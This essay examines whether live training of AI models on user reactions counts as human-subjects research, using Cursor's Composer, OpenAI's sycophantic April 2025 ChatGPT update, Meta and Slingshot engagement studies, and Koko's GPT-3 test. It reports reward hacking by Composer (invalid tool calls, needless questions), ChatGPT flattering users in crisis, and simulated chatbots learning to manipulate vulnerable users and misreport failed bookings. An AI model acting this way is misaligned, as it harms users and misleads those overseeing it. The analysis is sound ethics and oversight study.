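Cursor first used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model, which handled more than 400 million requests a day. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the developers of an open-source training system rebuilt that process for another editor. Their software counted a suggestion as rejected if the programmer ignored it for ten seconds or typed something else. They didn't have enough real users, so they had another AI model grade the suggestions from 0 to 10. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, which shows that the training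 code works but not how the system would affect users. The developers were preparing to test it in real businesses. Outside coding, *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system that chose how social networks responded to suspected abuse by live users.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which a model finds behaviour that scores well but defeats the purpose of the score.

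The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid command. Suppose a successful task earns +1, a failed one earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a difficult task 30 percent of the time. An attempt with valid commands then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while an invalid command gets the example discarded and in effect scores 0. Training therefore favoured invalid commands on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

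In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it was not penalized for code it did not write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, so the share of replies containing edits kept falling. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

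Jackson and colleagues argued that models find it harder to get away with such tricks in live use, because real users have work to finish and each trick amounts to a bug report. This holds only as far as the reward reflects what users want. The reward had encouraged the needless questions, and engineers had to find that problem by other means. Composer 2.5 also gamed its synthetic tasks, for example by recovering a deleted part of a program from a leftover cache file, but no user was waiting for that code, whereas programmers received the broken commands and needless questions during live training.

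Most of them probably lost some time, and a programmer can usually inspect an edit before relying on it. A reviewer might worry more about the signal that an edit "persists", because users also keep edits whose flaws they haven't noticed. An edit with a security hole that nobody finds for a year would count as a success in training, and the hole could harm the customers of whoever wrote the software.

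### Is a better model generalizable knowledge?

Nothing in Cursor's account suggests federal funding or a medical use, so neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's regulations would apply. The training could still fit the Common Rule's definition of research. The work is plainly systematic, because Cursor collects the same kinds of data in every cycle, scores them by a fixed method, and compares versions in a deployment experiment.

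It is harder to say whether the work is designed to produce generalizable knowledge. Cursor intends the updated model to work for new users and on new code, and it published the method, which other developers can copy. An academic at an American university made a stronger claim about OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, in a comment on Lizka's Effective Altruism Forum post about the model's release. The commenter called the release a massive behavioural experiment on more than 100 million users, and counted the model's learned parameters (its weights) as generalizable knowledge, along with insights into machine learning and into how people use the model.

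The commenter also suggested that OpenAI might have broken the Common Rule if it had ever received federal research money. That is doubtful, because the rule covers the research an agency supports, and a past grant for one project does not extend it to all the company's other work.

A model's parameters do "generalize" in the engineer's sense, since they produce useful output for requests that were not in the training data. But they are billions of numbers, and nobody can read a finding about programmers directly from them. If useful performance on new cases were enough to count as research, a spam filter that learns from the "junk" button would qualify, and so would a keyboard that learns which word people type next. Someone who favours wide review might accept that result, but it would stretch the regulation a long way, and most of the new "research" would be trivial.

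Cursor can argue, however, that its aim is a better product and that it would train Composer the same way if it published nothing. Hospitals make a similar argument when they call a project quality improvement. The argument is persuasive for a routine update, from which the company may learn only that the latest checkpoint passed its tests. It is weaker for developing the method. Cursor had to find out whether live reactions could improve a coding model, how fast the training cycle had to run and how models exploit it, and the answers are useful well beyond its own editor. The Belmont commission wanted review of any activity with an element of research, and this early work seems to have included research.

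Publication alone would not have brought in a review board. McKee (2023) found that about 9 percent of papers at two leading AI conferences reported collecting original data from people. Fewer than a quarter of those papers confirmed independent ethical review, informed consent or payment of participants. Some researchers may have done these things without reporting them, but the figures suggest that AI conferences were not enforcing practices that are standard in psychology.

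In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor wants regulators to update the definition of experimentation to include data-driven testing. She calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation and traces the problem partly to "continual beta", the practice of releasing unfinished software and watching people use it. Her change would settle Cursor's status more cleanly than arguing that model weights count as knowledge. But several of the harms she lists, such as students cheating and lawyers filing invented citations, would occur even if the developer learned nothing from its users, so a rule about experiments would not address them.

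### SACHRP and the diagnostic device

The closest thing to an official view came from SACHRP, the HHS advisory committee, in October 2022. It considered the argument that collecting data purely to train or validate an algorithm is not designed to produce generalizable knowledge. The committee accepted this for an algorithm that developers will apply only to the original dataset. For one meant for a broader community, or for data not yet collected, SACHRP thought the work was "directly akin to the development of a diagnostic tool". A company developing a blood test has to try it on some people before selling it for use on others, and the people in the trial are research participants. The committee wanted the same degree of oversight for AI tools.

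By that standard, Cursor's training is research, because the company uses current programmers to build a tool for future ones. The comparison also partly answers the objection to the parameters argument. Like a model's parameters, a blood test is not a written finding, but people still accept that developing one involves generalizable knowledge.

But almost every model a company deploys is meant for data it has not yet collected, so a supermarket model that predicts next week's milk sales from loyalty cards would qualify. Diagnostic tests are closely overseen because a wrong result can lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment, a reason that doesn't apply to most software. SACHRP's comparison is good evidence that building a tool can be research, but it does little to show that a code editor needs as much scrutiny as a cancer test. The comparison does not appear in an earlier version of the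 advice, which the committee approved in July 2022 and HHS still has online.

SACHRP expected the rules to place little burden on AI researchers. It thought the exemption for secondary research could cover much of their work. Most of the rest would probably pose minimal risk and qualify for expedited review, which a single reviewer can carry out, and a board would very likely waive consent. But the committee concluded that much AI research complied with the rules without necessarily protecting people adequately, partly because developers were using exemptions written before large-scale data collection.

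These predictions fit Cursor less well than they first appear to. SACHRP was mainly discussing data that already existed, such as medical records and social media posts. It treated mobile health devices differently because their developers collect data to build the AI, and it expected participants in such research to have the protection of informed consent. Cursor's cycle has features of both. Programmers would be using the editor anyway, but the company releases each checkpoint partly to obtain their reactions to it. An exemption for reusing old data fits Cursor poorly because its process keeps changing what users receive.

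None of this was binding. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025) describes SACHRP as a group of expert volunteers that had advised the government since 2003. HHS terminated it on March 31, 2025. HHS's research-protection office had returned to the subject in September 2024 with a workshop on AI in human research, but *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (Azar, 2024) describes these workshops as a place for open dialogue, so the event did not turn the committee's advice into a rule.

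### Are programmers the subjects if Cursor is studying Composer?

Even if the training is research, Cursor could reply that it is studying a model, not the programmers who use it. The Common Rule protects people "about whom" an investigator obtains information, and Cursor has little interest in any particular programmer.

SACHRP similarly considered whether photographs that a researcher gathers from websites to describe human faces in general are "about" the people in them. The committee compared this with collecting blood samples to establish the normal range for a laboratory test. Researchers running such a study don't care about any one donor's result, but the "about whom" wording still applies to the donors. SACHRP concluded that the regulation's drafters had not intended boards to ask whether identifiable information was really about someone, and that asking would only add to the boards'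 work.

The rule's exemption for taste tests of food also suggests that studying a product can make its consumers human subjects. A company running a taste test wants to learn about the food, and it does so from people's reactions. The exemption would be unnecessary if this kind of study could never involve human subjects.

Cursor's reward signals are also records of what people did, such as whether they kept an edit or sent an annoyed reply. The company trains on live users because it can't simulate their behaviour. If the training is research, the users are very probably its subjects. But changing someone's environment counts as an "intervention" only when an investigator does it for research purposes. If a company can show that its training isn't research because it isn't designed to produce generalizable knowledge, then its users aren't research subjects either.

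Without using the regulation's terms, *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* argues that experiments meant only to improve a technical system are increasingly experiments on humans, because they systematically vary what users experience. One example is deliberately slowing down a web page to see how people respond. This description seems right, but it doesn't show that an ethics board should review each such experiment.

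### Experiments that nobody designed

In an ordinary A/B test, a person decides what to compare. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, examined systems that make this decision themselves, a practice they called autonomous experimentation. Such a system has to balance exploration, which means trying options whose value is uncertain, with exploitation, which means using the option that has worked best so far.

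Suppose a coding assistant can answer a vague request by editing at once or by asking a question. In 100 trials of each, users were satisfied with 60 of the immediate edits and 55 of the questions. A system that only exploited what it had learned would now always edit. But a gap of five in samples this small could easily be luck, so the system might keep asking questions in 10 percent of cases to learn more. Over the next 10,000 requests, 1,000 users would get a question. If the gap is real, about 50 fewer of them would be satisfied than if the system had always edited. An A/B test that split the same requests evenly would leave about 250 fewer users satisfied.

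This is an old argument for such systems. Mathematicians call the problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), its original motivation was to design "ethical" medical trials, which would yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

Bird and colleagues nevertheless thought that autonomous experiments carried risks of their own, and that some common ways of reducing those risks were hard to apply. In a talk on the paper, they applied the three Belmont principles to the users of such systems. Each principle is harder to satisfy when software picks the treatments. Researchers can't describe an experiment in a consent form before the system has chosen it. A system that explores most where it is least certain may also keep experimenting on unusual users, because it has less data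 about people like them.

Cursor doesn't describe a separate exploration step, but language models normally choose their words partly at random, so Composer constantly tries slightly different approaches, and training strengthens the ones that earn rewards. This is how Composer came to ask so many clarifying questions. No engineer proposed testing whether programmers would accept more questions and fewer edits, and people at Cursor found out about the change only after it had reached users. A review board that asked for a list of planned experiments would not have learned about it.

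### What would a board approve?

One checkpoint every five hours is about 1,750 a year. That is a maximum, since Cursor described five hours as the shortest interval it could manage. If a single reviewer spent one hour on each version, the reviews would take 44 forty-hour weeks, and the reviewer would have to make each decision before the next checkpoint was ready. A full board that met monthly would have about 145 versions to review at each meeting, and users would already be on newer ones by the time the members read about them.

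Alternatively, the board could approve the procedure. The company would tell the board what it records, how it turns reactions into rewards, which users it includes, what tests a checkpoint must pass, and what would make it stop and restore an earlier version. New weights produced within those limits would need no further permission, but a change to the reward would, unless it removed an immediate hazard. In Cursor's case, the board would have heard about the two corrections to the reward and perhaps a handful of similar changes each year. Regulators of medical devices already approve some plans for future changes in advance.

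This is workable, but the board would be approving a process without knowing what it will produce. Composer developed a habit of asking questions while the reward stayed the same, so a board that reviewed only changes to the procedure would have missed it. The board would need regular figures on the model's behavior, including how often it edits, asks questions and issues broken commands.

Slow decline is another problem, because Cursor's tests check for significant regressions and can miss a small loss in each update. If every update made the model 0.1 percent worse in some respect, it would be 9.5 percent worse after 100 updates, or about three weeks at full speed. A board could require the company to compare each new checkpoint with both the previous one and a fixed version from months earlier.

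How much review is worthwhile depends on what the model does. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) argue that traditional review boards struggle to keep pace with AI in healthcare, and they propose matching oversight to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. Under that approach, a coding assistant whose users can check its work would get a light review when live training starts and little afterwards. A chatbot that people consult about suicidal thoughts would need far more review if it were retrained on the same five-hour cycle, because its users are less able to spot a bad answer and a few hours of exposure could do lasting harm.

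The practicability condition for a waiver of consent may be hard to meet, because a company could start with volunteers. RLinf proposed trying live training first on users who had opted in to experiments with new models. If volunteers supplied only 5 percent of the requests to Cursor's Tab model, that would still be 20 million a day. Volunteers might differ from other programmers, and Composer may need more data than they could supply, but a company would have to show this before a board could fairly call consent impracticable.

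Agreement would also have to be voluntary, which may become harder to ensure. Jackson and colleagues wrote that Cursor was exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Training a model on data from one firm's staff for that firm's use looks less like producing generalizable knowledge, so the case for calling it research is weaker. But employees would be using a tool their employer had chosen, and they might find it much harder to refuse to supply data than a customer who can switch to another editor.

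## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: was the risk to users minimal?

Unlike a programmer reviewing an edit from Cursor's model, someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine often can't check the answer, and may be grateful for a bad one. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' approval and tested on a small group of people, who liked it. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged some of their bad ideas.

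### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with several reward signals, which covered correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

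The new version then generally did well in the company's automated tests, and people in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Yet Fortune pointed out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, included a rule against flattering users. Some of the expert testers who try each new model before launch said this one "felt" slightly off.

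*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported what the A/B test had measured. OpenAI had tried a handful of candidate versions on users, and the winner was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Employees opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but the company launched HH anyway. OpenAI has also said that it weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and decided to go with the results.

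The launch began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies they reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

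The rollback gave users a version that was less flattering than HH but that OpenAI still did not consider right. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already complained were too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

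### Why approval can harm the people who give it

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks immediately after reading a reply. If the reply persuades them to leave a job or stop a treatment, the consequences may take months to appear, and the rating stays positive. People misled by a reply also have trouble recognizing that it deserves a low rating. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compares how novices solved problems with a model that always echoed their beliefs and with one that corrected them, and concludes that sycophantic models mislead novices.

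A small change in how a company weighs its reward signals can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a user wants to stop taking a medicine, and the model could give a careful reply or a flattering one. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, the careful reply gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.3 from the signal that predicts thumbs-up, while the flattering reply gets 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90 percent of the total, the careful reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.45. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55, and training then makes flattery more likely.

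OpenAI had a reason to use ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Sycophancy also has sources other than user ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before any training on feedback. It also cites an analysis of ratings that Anthropic, another AI company, had collected for training, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. GG was already too flattering before OpenAI added the extra signal, which is consistent with sycophancy having other sources. Removing the thumbs ratings from training would probably have reduced the sycophancy but not ended it.

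### When only 2 percent of users reward manipulation

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated a more serious version of this failure in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as returning to drug use, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some simulated users approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, while the others approved of sound advice.

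Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them to do things that would hurt them and gave everybody else appropriate advice. This is the best strategy for maximising approval because it pleases both groups. It also means that an average across all users would hide the harm. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

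The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of it. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In a travel-booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

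In this simulation, other language models played the users, and the trained models were much weaker than GPT-4o. It shows that models can learn targeted manipulation from the ratings, but not how often this happens in a commercial product. Williams and colleagues did not repeat it with real people, partly because that might have raised ethical problems. Companies do train and test models on real users' reactions, though with safeguards and less extreme rewards.

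### Live tests at Meta and Slingshot

Meta, which owns Facebook, published such a test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the company's chatbot could react to a reply with a heart emoji, called "Love", and did so for only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a second model to predict these reactions, then used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

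The version with a moderate weight on Love received 9.7 percent more hearts than the baseline. The version with an aggressive weight received 28 percent more, or about 0.28 extra hearts per thousand replies. On Meta's offline measure, helpfulness fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one. Safety scores also fell. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so training on hearts led the models to say goodbye too soon. "Bye" appeared in 0.72 percent of baseline replies and 2.8 percent of the aggressive version's. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be especially likely to rely on a chatbot emotionally.

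*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, describes 15 versions of a model for the company's social chat characters. Meta typically gave each version to 10 percent of users in a week-long A/B test. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8 percent rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4 percent rise in how much they used them. The researchers decided against training directly on thumbs-up predictions because people tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the signal favored flattery, as it had with ChatGPT. The researchers relied mainly on trained annotators instead and used thumbs-up predictions only to help select training examples. This removed one route to sycophancy, but the goal was still engagement, which doesn't measure whether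 people are better off.

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, tested for this danger before it involved users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to make 39 predictions about what users would do next, such as whether they would agree, gain an insight or return another day. In simulated conversations, rewarding agreement alone produced 95 percent of the predicted gain in retention from rewarding a balanced mix of 26 of these predictions. Rewarding agreement also appeared to reduce users' distress, but the simulated users were writing shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were disclosing less, not feeling better. A company that monitored expressions of distress could have mistaken the more harmful version for the safer one.

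Zhu and colleagues did not test the single-signal versions on real people because of the risk to vulnerable users. They deployed only a version trained on the balanced mix, in a three-week test with about 6,700 people in each group. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week by 2.60 points. Reported insight and positive feelings also increased. The company said it would have stopped the test if distress or complaints had risen.

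An IRB considered this study but exempted the analysis as a study of archival records. Users had agreed to research use of their data, while the company assigned them to versions of Ash under its terms of service. Facebook's study had avoided full review through much the same split between experiment and dataset. Ash's makers took more care than Facebook had, but they did so on their own initiative rather than because of the board's decision.

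### Minimal risk across 500 million users

No federal rule required review of OpenAI's A/B test. Choosing the best of several candidate models is also close to pure product testing, so the company could reasonably deny that the test was research. If it was research, the users were subjects, because OpenAI changed the replies they got and studied their reactions. A board reviewing the test would have had to decide whether the risk was minimal.

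OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the new version seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a rate chosen only for illustration, a test on 1 percent of users would expose 5 million people and harm about 50 of them. A full launch would harm about 5,000, though each person's risk would be the same.

The A/B test would probably have missed those 50 cases even if OpenAI had been looking for them. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, the company estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 5 million would include about 3,500 such users whichever version they got. Two such groups could easily differ by 80 cases through chance, so an extra 50 would not stand out. To find them, OpenAI would have had to read the troubling conversations, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it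 was not yet searching for signs of psychological distress. The Slingshot test was far too small to detect a harm this rare. At one case in 100,000, only 0.07 cases would be expected among its 6,700 users.

A short A/B test can also miss risks that take time to appear. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that a chatbot's earlier replies affect what people ask it next, so the two groups in a test can gradually start having different kinds of conversation. A user might confide a delusion only after weeks of encouragement, when a short test would already be over.

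### Whose daily life sets the baseline?

The estimate of 0.07 percent came to 560,000 of the 800 million people using ChatGPT each week by then. Another 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million, showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. At these rates, a test on millions of users will include thousands of people who may be in crisis, though the figures are not diagnoses and don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these signs.

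The Common Rule compares the risks of research with those of "daily life" but doesn't specify whose. The better reading is to take the ordinary life of a healthy person as the baseline and then assess what the experiment could do to its actual subjects. Using the subject's own life as the baseline would give the least protection to the people who need it most. A person in a manic episode, for example, already faces serious dangers, so an experimenter could add a good deal of risk and still call it minimal. With a healthy person's life as the baseline, a chatbot that encourages someone to trust voices in the walls clearly exceeds minimal risk for that person.

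The average risk of one in 100,000 may then be the wrong number to use. A sycophantic reply to a question about pasta harms nobody, and most of the danger probably falls on a small group. In the table, the illustrative total of 5,000 serious harms from a full launch stays the same, and only the group that bears them varies. The middle rows use the 5 to 15 percent of the population who are prone to delusional thinking according to some studies, a range that Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite.

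| If all the harm falls on | People among 500 million users | Risk to each |
|---|---|---|
| Every user equally | 500 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| The 15 percent prone to delusional thinking | 75 million | 1 in 15,000 |
| The 5 percent prone to delusional thinking | 25 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| The 0.07 percent with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 350,000 | 1 in 70 |

A one-in-100,000 chance of serious harm might count as an everyday risk, but a one-in-70 chance does not. The true figures are unknown. A defender of OpenAI could also fairly reply that almost any popular product is dangerous to somebody. A board would also compare HH with GG, the version people would otherwise have used. GG was itself sycophantic, so HH added less risk than a comparison with a neutral chatbot would suggest.

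The A/B test probably posed minimal risk to most of the people in it, but more than minimal risk to users who were already losing touch with reality. OpenAI could not assume that the test group would include no such users. A review board could still have allowed a small test with better monitoring or with volunteers. It would have had more difficulty waiving consent, because a waiver requires that the research as a whole pose no more than minimal risk.

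### Lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and they are not limited to the days when HH was in use.

In the best-known lawsuit, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death. He had begun discussing suicide with it in March, weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update can't explain how those conversations started. After the parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but did not admit legal responsibility. In July 2026, Digitalic's *Sycophancy* described the case as bringing chatbot sycophancy before a jury.

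Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records companies' misconduct, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic. The site also lists a suit that eight American states filed on October 14, 2026, over alleged harm to children. Two days later, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another case from that autumn, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication.

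These are all allegations, and none of this coverage reports a court finding that ChatGPT caused a death. Most of the claims concern GPT-4o or ChatGPT generally rather than the April A/B test specifically, so a verdict either way would not necessarily show how risky that test was.

### Who gained and who bore the risk

A board applying the principle of beneficence would have asked who stood to gain from HH. Many users may have enjoyed it, and OpenAI intended it to be more capable as well as more pleasant. The company gained from people returning more often. Its spokeswoman told the New York Times that return visits matter because they show that ChatGPT is useful. But a trial OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found the worst average outcomes among the heaviest users, so frequent use is weak evidence of benefit. The risk fell mainly on people in fragile mental states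 and on their families, who had not chosen to use the product.

OpenAI could also have reduced the risk easily. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and such a test exposes no users. OpenAI was developing its own but had not finished it. Trying the model on people before running an available laboratory test is hard to reconcile with beneficence, even if the chance of harm is low. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

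An ordinary IRB might not have spotted the danger, because few of its members would know how reward signals interact and the company's figures would have looked reassuring. But a board doesn't need to understand the training to ask what harm the company will measure, which users could suffer most, and what result would stop the test. OpenAI measured approval and use rather than harm, so it would have had no good answer to the first question. Meyer's defence of A/B tests is weaker here for the same reason.

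The specialists at OpenAI noticed the problem but lacked the power to stop the launch. A board would have had the power to stop a research study, but that might not have helped, because it would have reviewed the small A/B test, and the launch that followed was a business decision. In the illustration above, the test accounts for 50 serious harms and the launch for 5,000. A board could have prevented most of the harm only if its authority had extended to releases, or if the company had agreed not to launch a version until the board had seen the results and the testers' objections.

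### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's second account of the episode, published on May 2, 2025, promised changes to how the company tests and releases models:

- It would treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model before release.
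- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- In some cases it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try a model and comment on it before launch.

Georgetown Law noted that by the end of July, OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, however, that GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. A comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI also began suggesting breaks during long sessions, searching conversations for signs of self-harm, and alerting parents in some cases.

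Many users disliked the safer model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and in October announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o if users wanted. Letting people choose a warm personality respects their autonomy better than giving it to everyone, but those most likely to choose it may include people it harms. Also in October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and pointed them to a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, Newsday carried a report that Altman had declared a "code red" to improve the chatbot's speed, reliability and personalisation. These targets put pressure on the same decision that had gone wrong in April, though they don't prove that OpenAI broke its promises.

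It is unclear from these accounts whether OpenAI has run the alpha phase. The phase would come closer to informed consent than the A/B test did if OpenAI told volunteers about the risks as well as the new features. But people who volunteer to try new models may differ from the users most at risk, so a good result among volunteers might not hold for those users. And once the phase ended, everyone else would get the new version by default.

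## Two mental-health chatbot studies, one reviewed and one not

Weeks before the April update, OpenAI published a month-long trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects. An IRB had approved the trial, and the participants had agreed to take part. More than two years earlier, a small service called Koko had tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on people seeking emotional support, without asking an IRB to review the test.

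### Koko's test of GPT-3

Koko is a free service on which people in distress get advice from other users. On the chat platform Discord, a bot asks what is troubling them, passes the problem to another user, and asks them to help someone else while they wait. In October 2022, Koko began letting helpers use GPT-3 to draft a reply, which they could edit, send or reject. Koko's founder, Rob Morris, said that about 4,000 people were supported and more than 30,000 messages were written with the AI's help, according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). He told Gizmodo, for *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that Koko stopped using GPT-3 after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile".

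Morris announced the results on Twitter in January 2023. Users had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone (p < 0.001), and response times had halved to well under a minute. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference in ratings, but the difference could still be tiny. If users had rated 30,000 messages of each kind, a gap of *d* = 0.03 would have been enough to reach that p-value. Helpers also chose when to use the bot, so they may have used it for easier problems. And a high rating doesn't show that the recipient felt better, as OpenAI later learned with ChatGPT.

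Morris also wrote that the approach stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped to write the messages. Many readers took this as an admission that Koko had hidden the AI from its users. Morris replied that by "people" he meant himself and his team. He said Koko had introduced users to the bot when they joined, and that each message was labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist updated *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to include his explanation.

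If Morris is right, Koko did not conceal the AI. But Koko promised "real people who truly get you" on its Discord page, and recipients could not learn from a label on a message that the service was trying out an unproven tool. He also says recipients could decide whether to read the message, but someone in distress who declined would have gone without that reply.

### Why Morris thought consent rules did not apply

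Everyone agrees to Koko's terms before using it, and *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports Morris's view that this made further consent unnecessary. He also told Vice that the test added no risk and involved no deception, that Koko collected no email addresses, phone numbers or usernames, and that it had no plan to publish a study. He said the work would have counted as exempt at a university, as earlier and more complex Koko research had.

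His strongest point is that Koko was not a university. None of the reports mentions federal funding, and without it the Common Rule would not have applied. His claim about what a university would have decided is weaker. As with Facebook's experiment, leaving out names would not have taken the test outside the definition of human subjects research. The closest exemption, for benign behavioral interventions, covers only adults who agree beforehand, and New Scientist reports that most of Koko's more than 2 million users had been adolescents. A university board would probably have had to review the test, though it might have approved it.

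The risk is hard to judge. A person approved every message, which is a safeguard, and untrained helpers can give bad advice without AI. But John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, pointed out that the helpers' lack of training also made the AI more worrying. Morris said some messages seemed to have gone out largely unedited, and the halved response times suggest some helpers checked the drafts only briefly.

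A board could have asked Koko to try the drafts on invented problems first, exclude minors and people in immediate danger, tell users about the test, and check whether anyone felt worse afterwards. None of this would have taken much work for a test lasting a few days.

Koko had just finished a more sensitive experiment that did reach a university's review office. In August and September 2022, it identified social media users aged 18 to 25 whose posts contained words suggesting a crisis. It randomly gave each person either a hotline number or a one-minute interactive exercise that helped them make a safety plan and told them how to reach a hotline. Among the 374 participants, those given the exercise reported a larger drop in hopelessness ten minutes later. Participants had consented only to Koko's terms and privacy policy.

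Jessica Schleider, a psychologist at Stony Brook University and a co-author, said the university's IRB office had determined that her lab's part was not human subjects research. Koko had designed the study and collected the data, and the lab analysed them with identities removed. Cornell had reasoned similarly about the Facebook data. Schleider and Morris had worked together before. Dobias, Morris and Schleider's *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (2022) evaluated three short online courses meant to reduce hopelessness and self-hate and strengthen the desire to stop self-harm.

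Morris defended not seeking separate consent in the crisis study by arguing that a form at that moment would have driven many people away from help. That is a serious argument for a waiver, but a board should have weighed it against the danger of trying an unproven exercise on people who might be suicidal. The university's decision meant that its board was not required to do so.

### The trial that a board approved

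*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more formal study. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) obtained approval from WCG, a commercial IRB. They publicly registered their research questions beforehand, which makes it harder to choose favourable ones once the data are in. Participants explicitly consented to the use of their conversations and individual data, and received $100 for completing the study.

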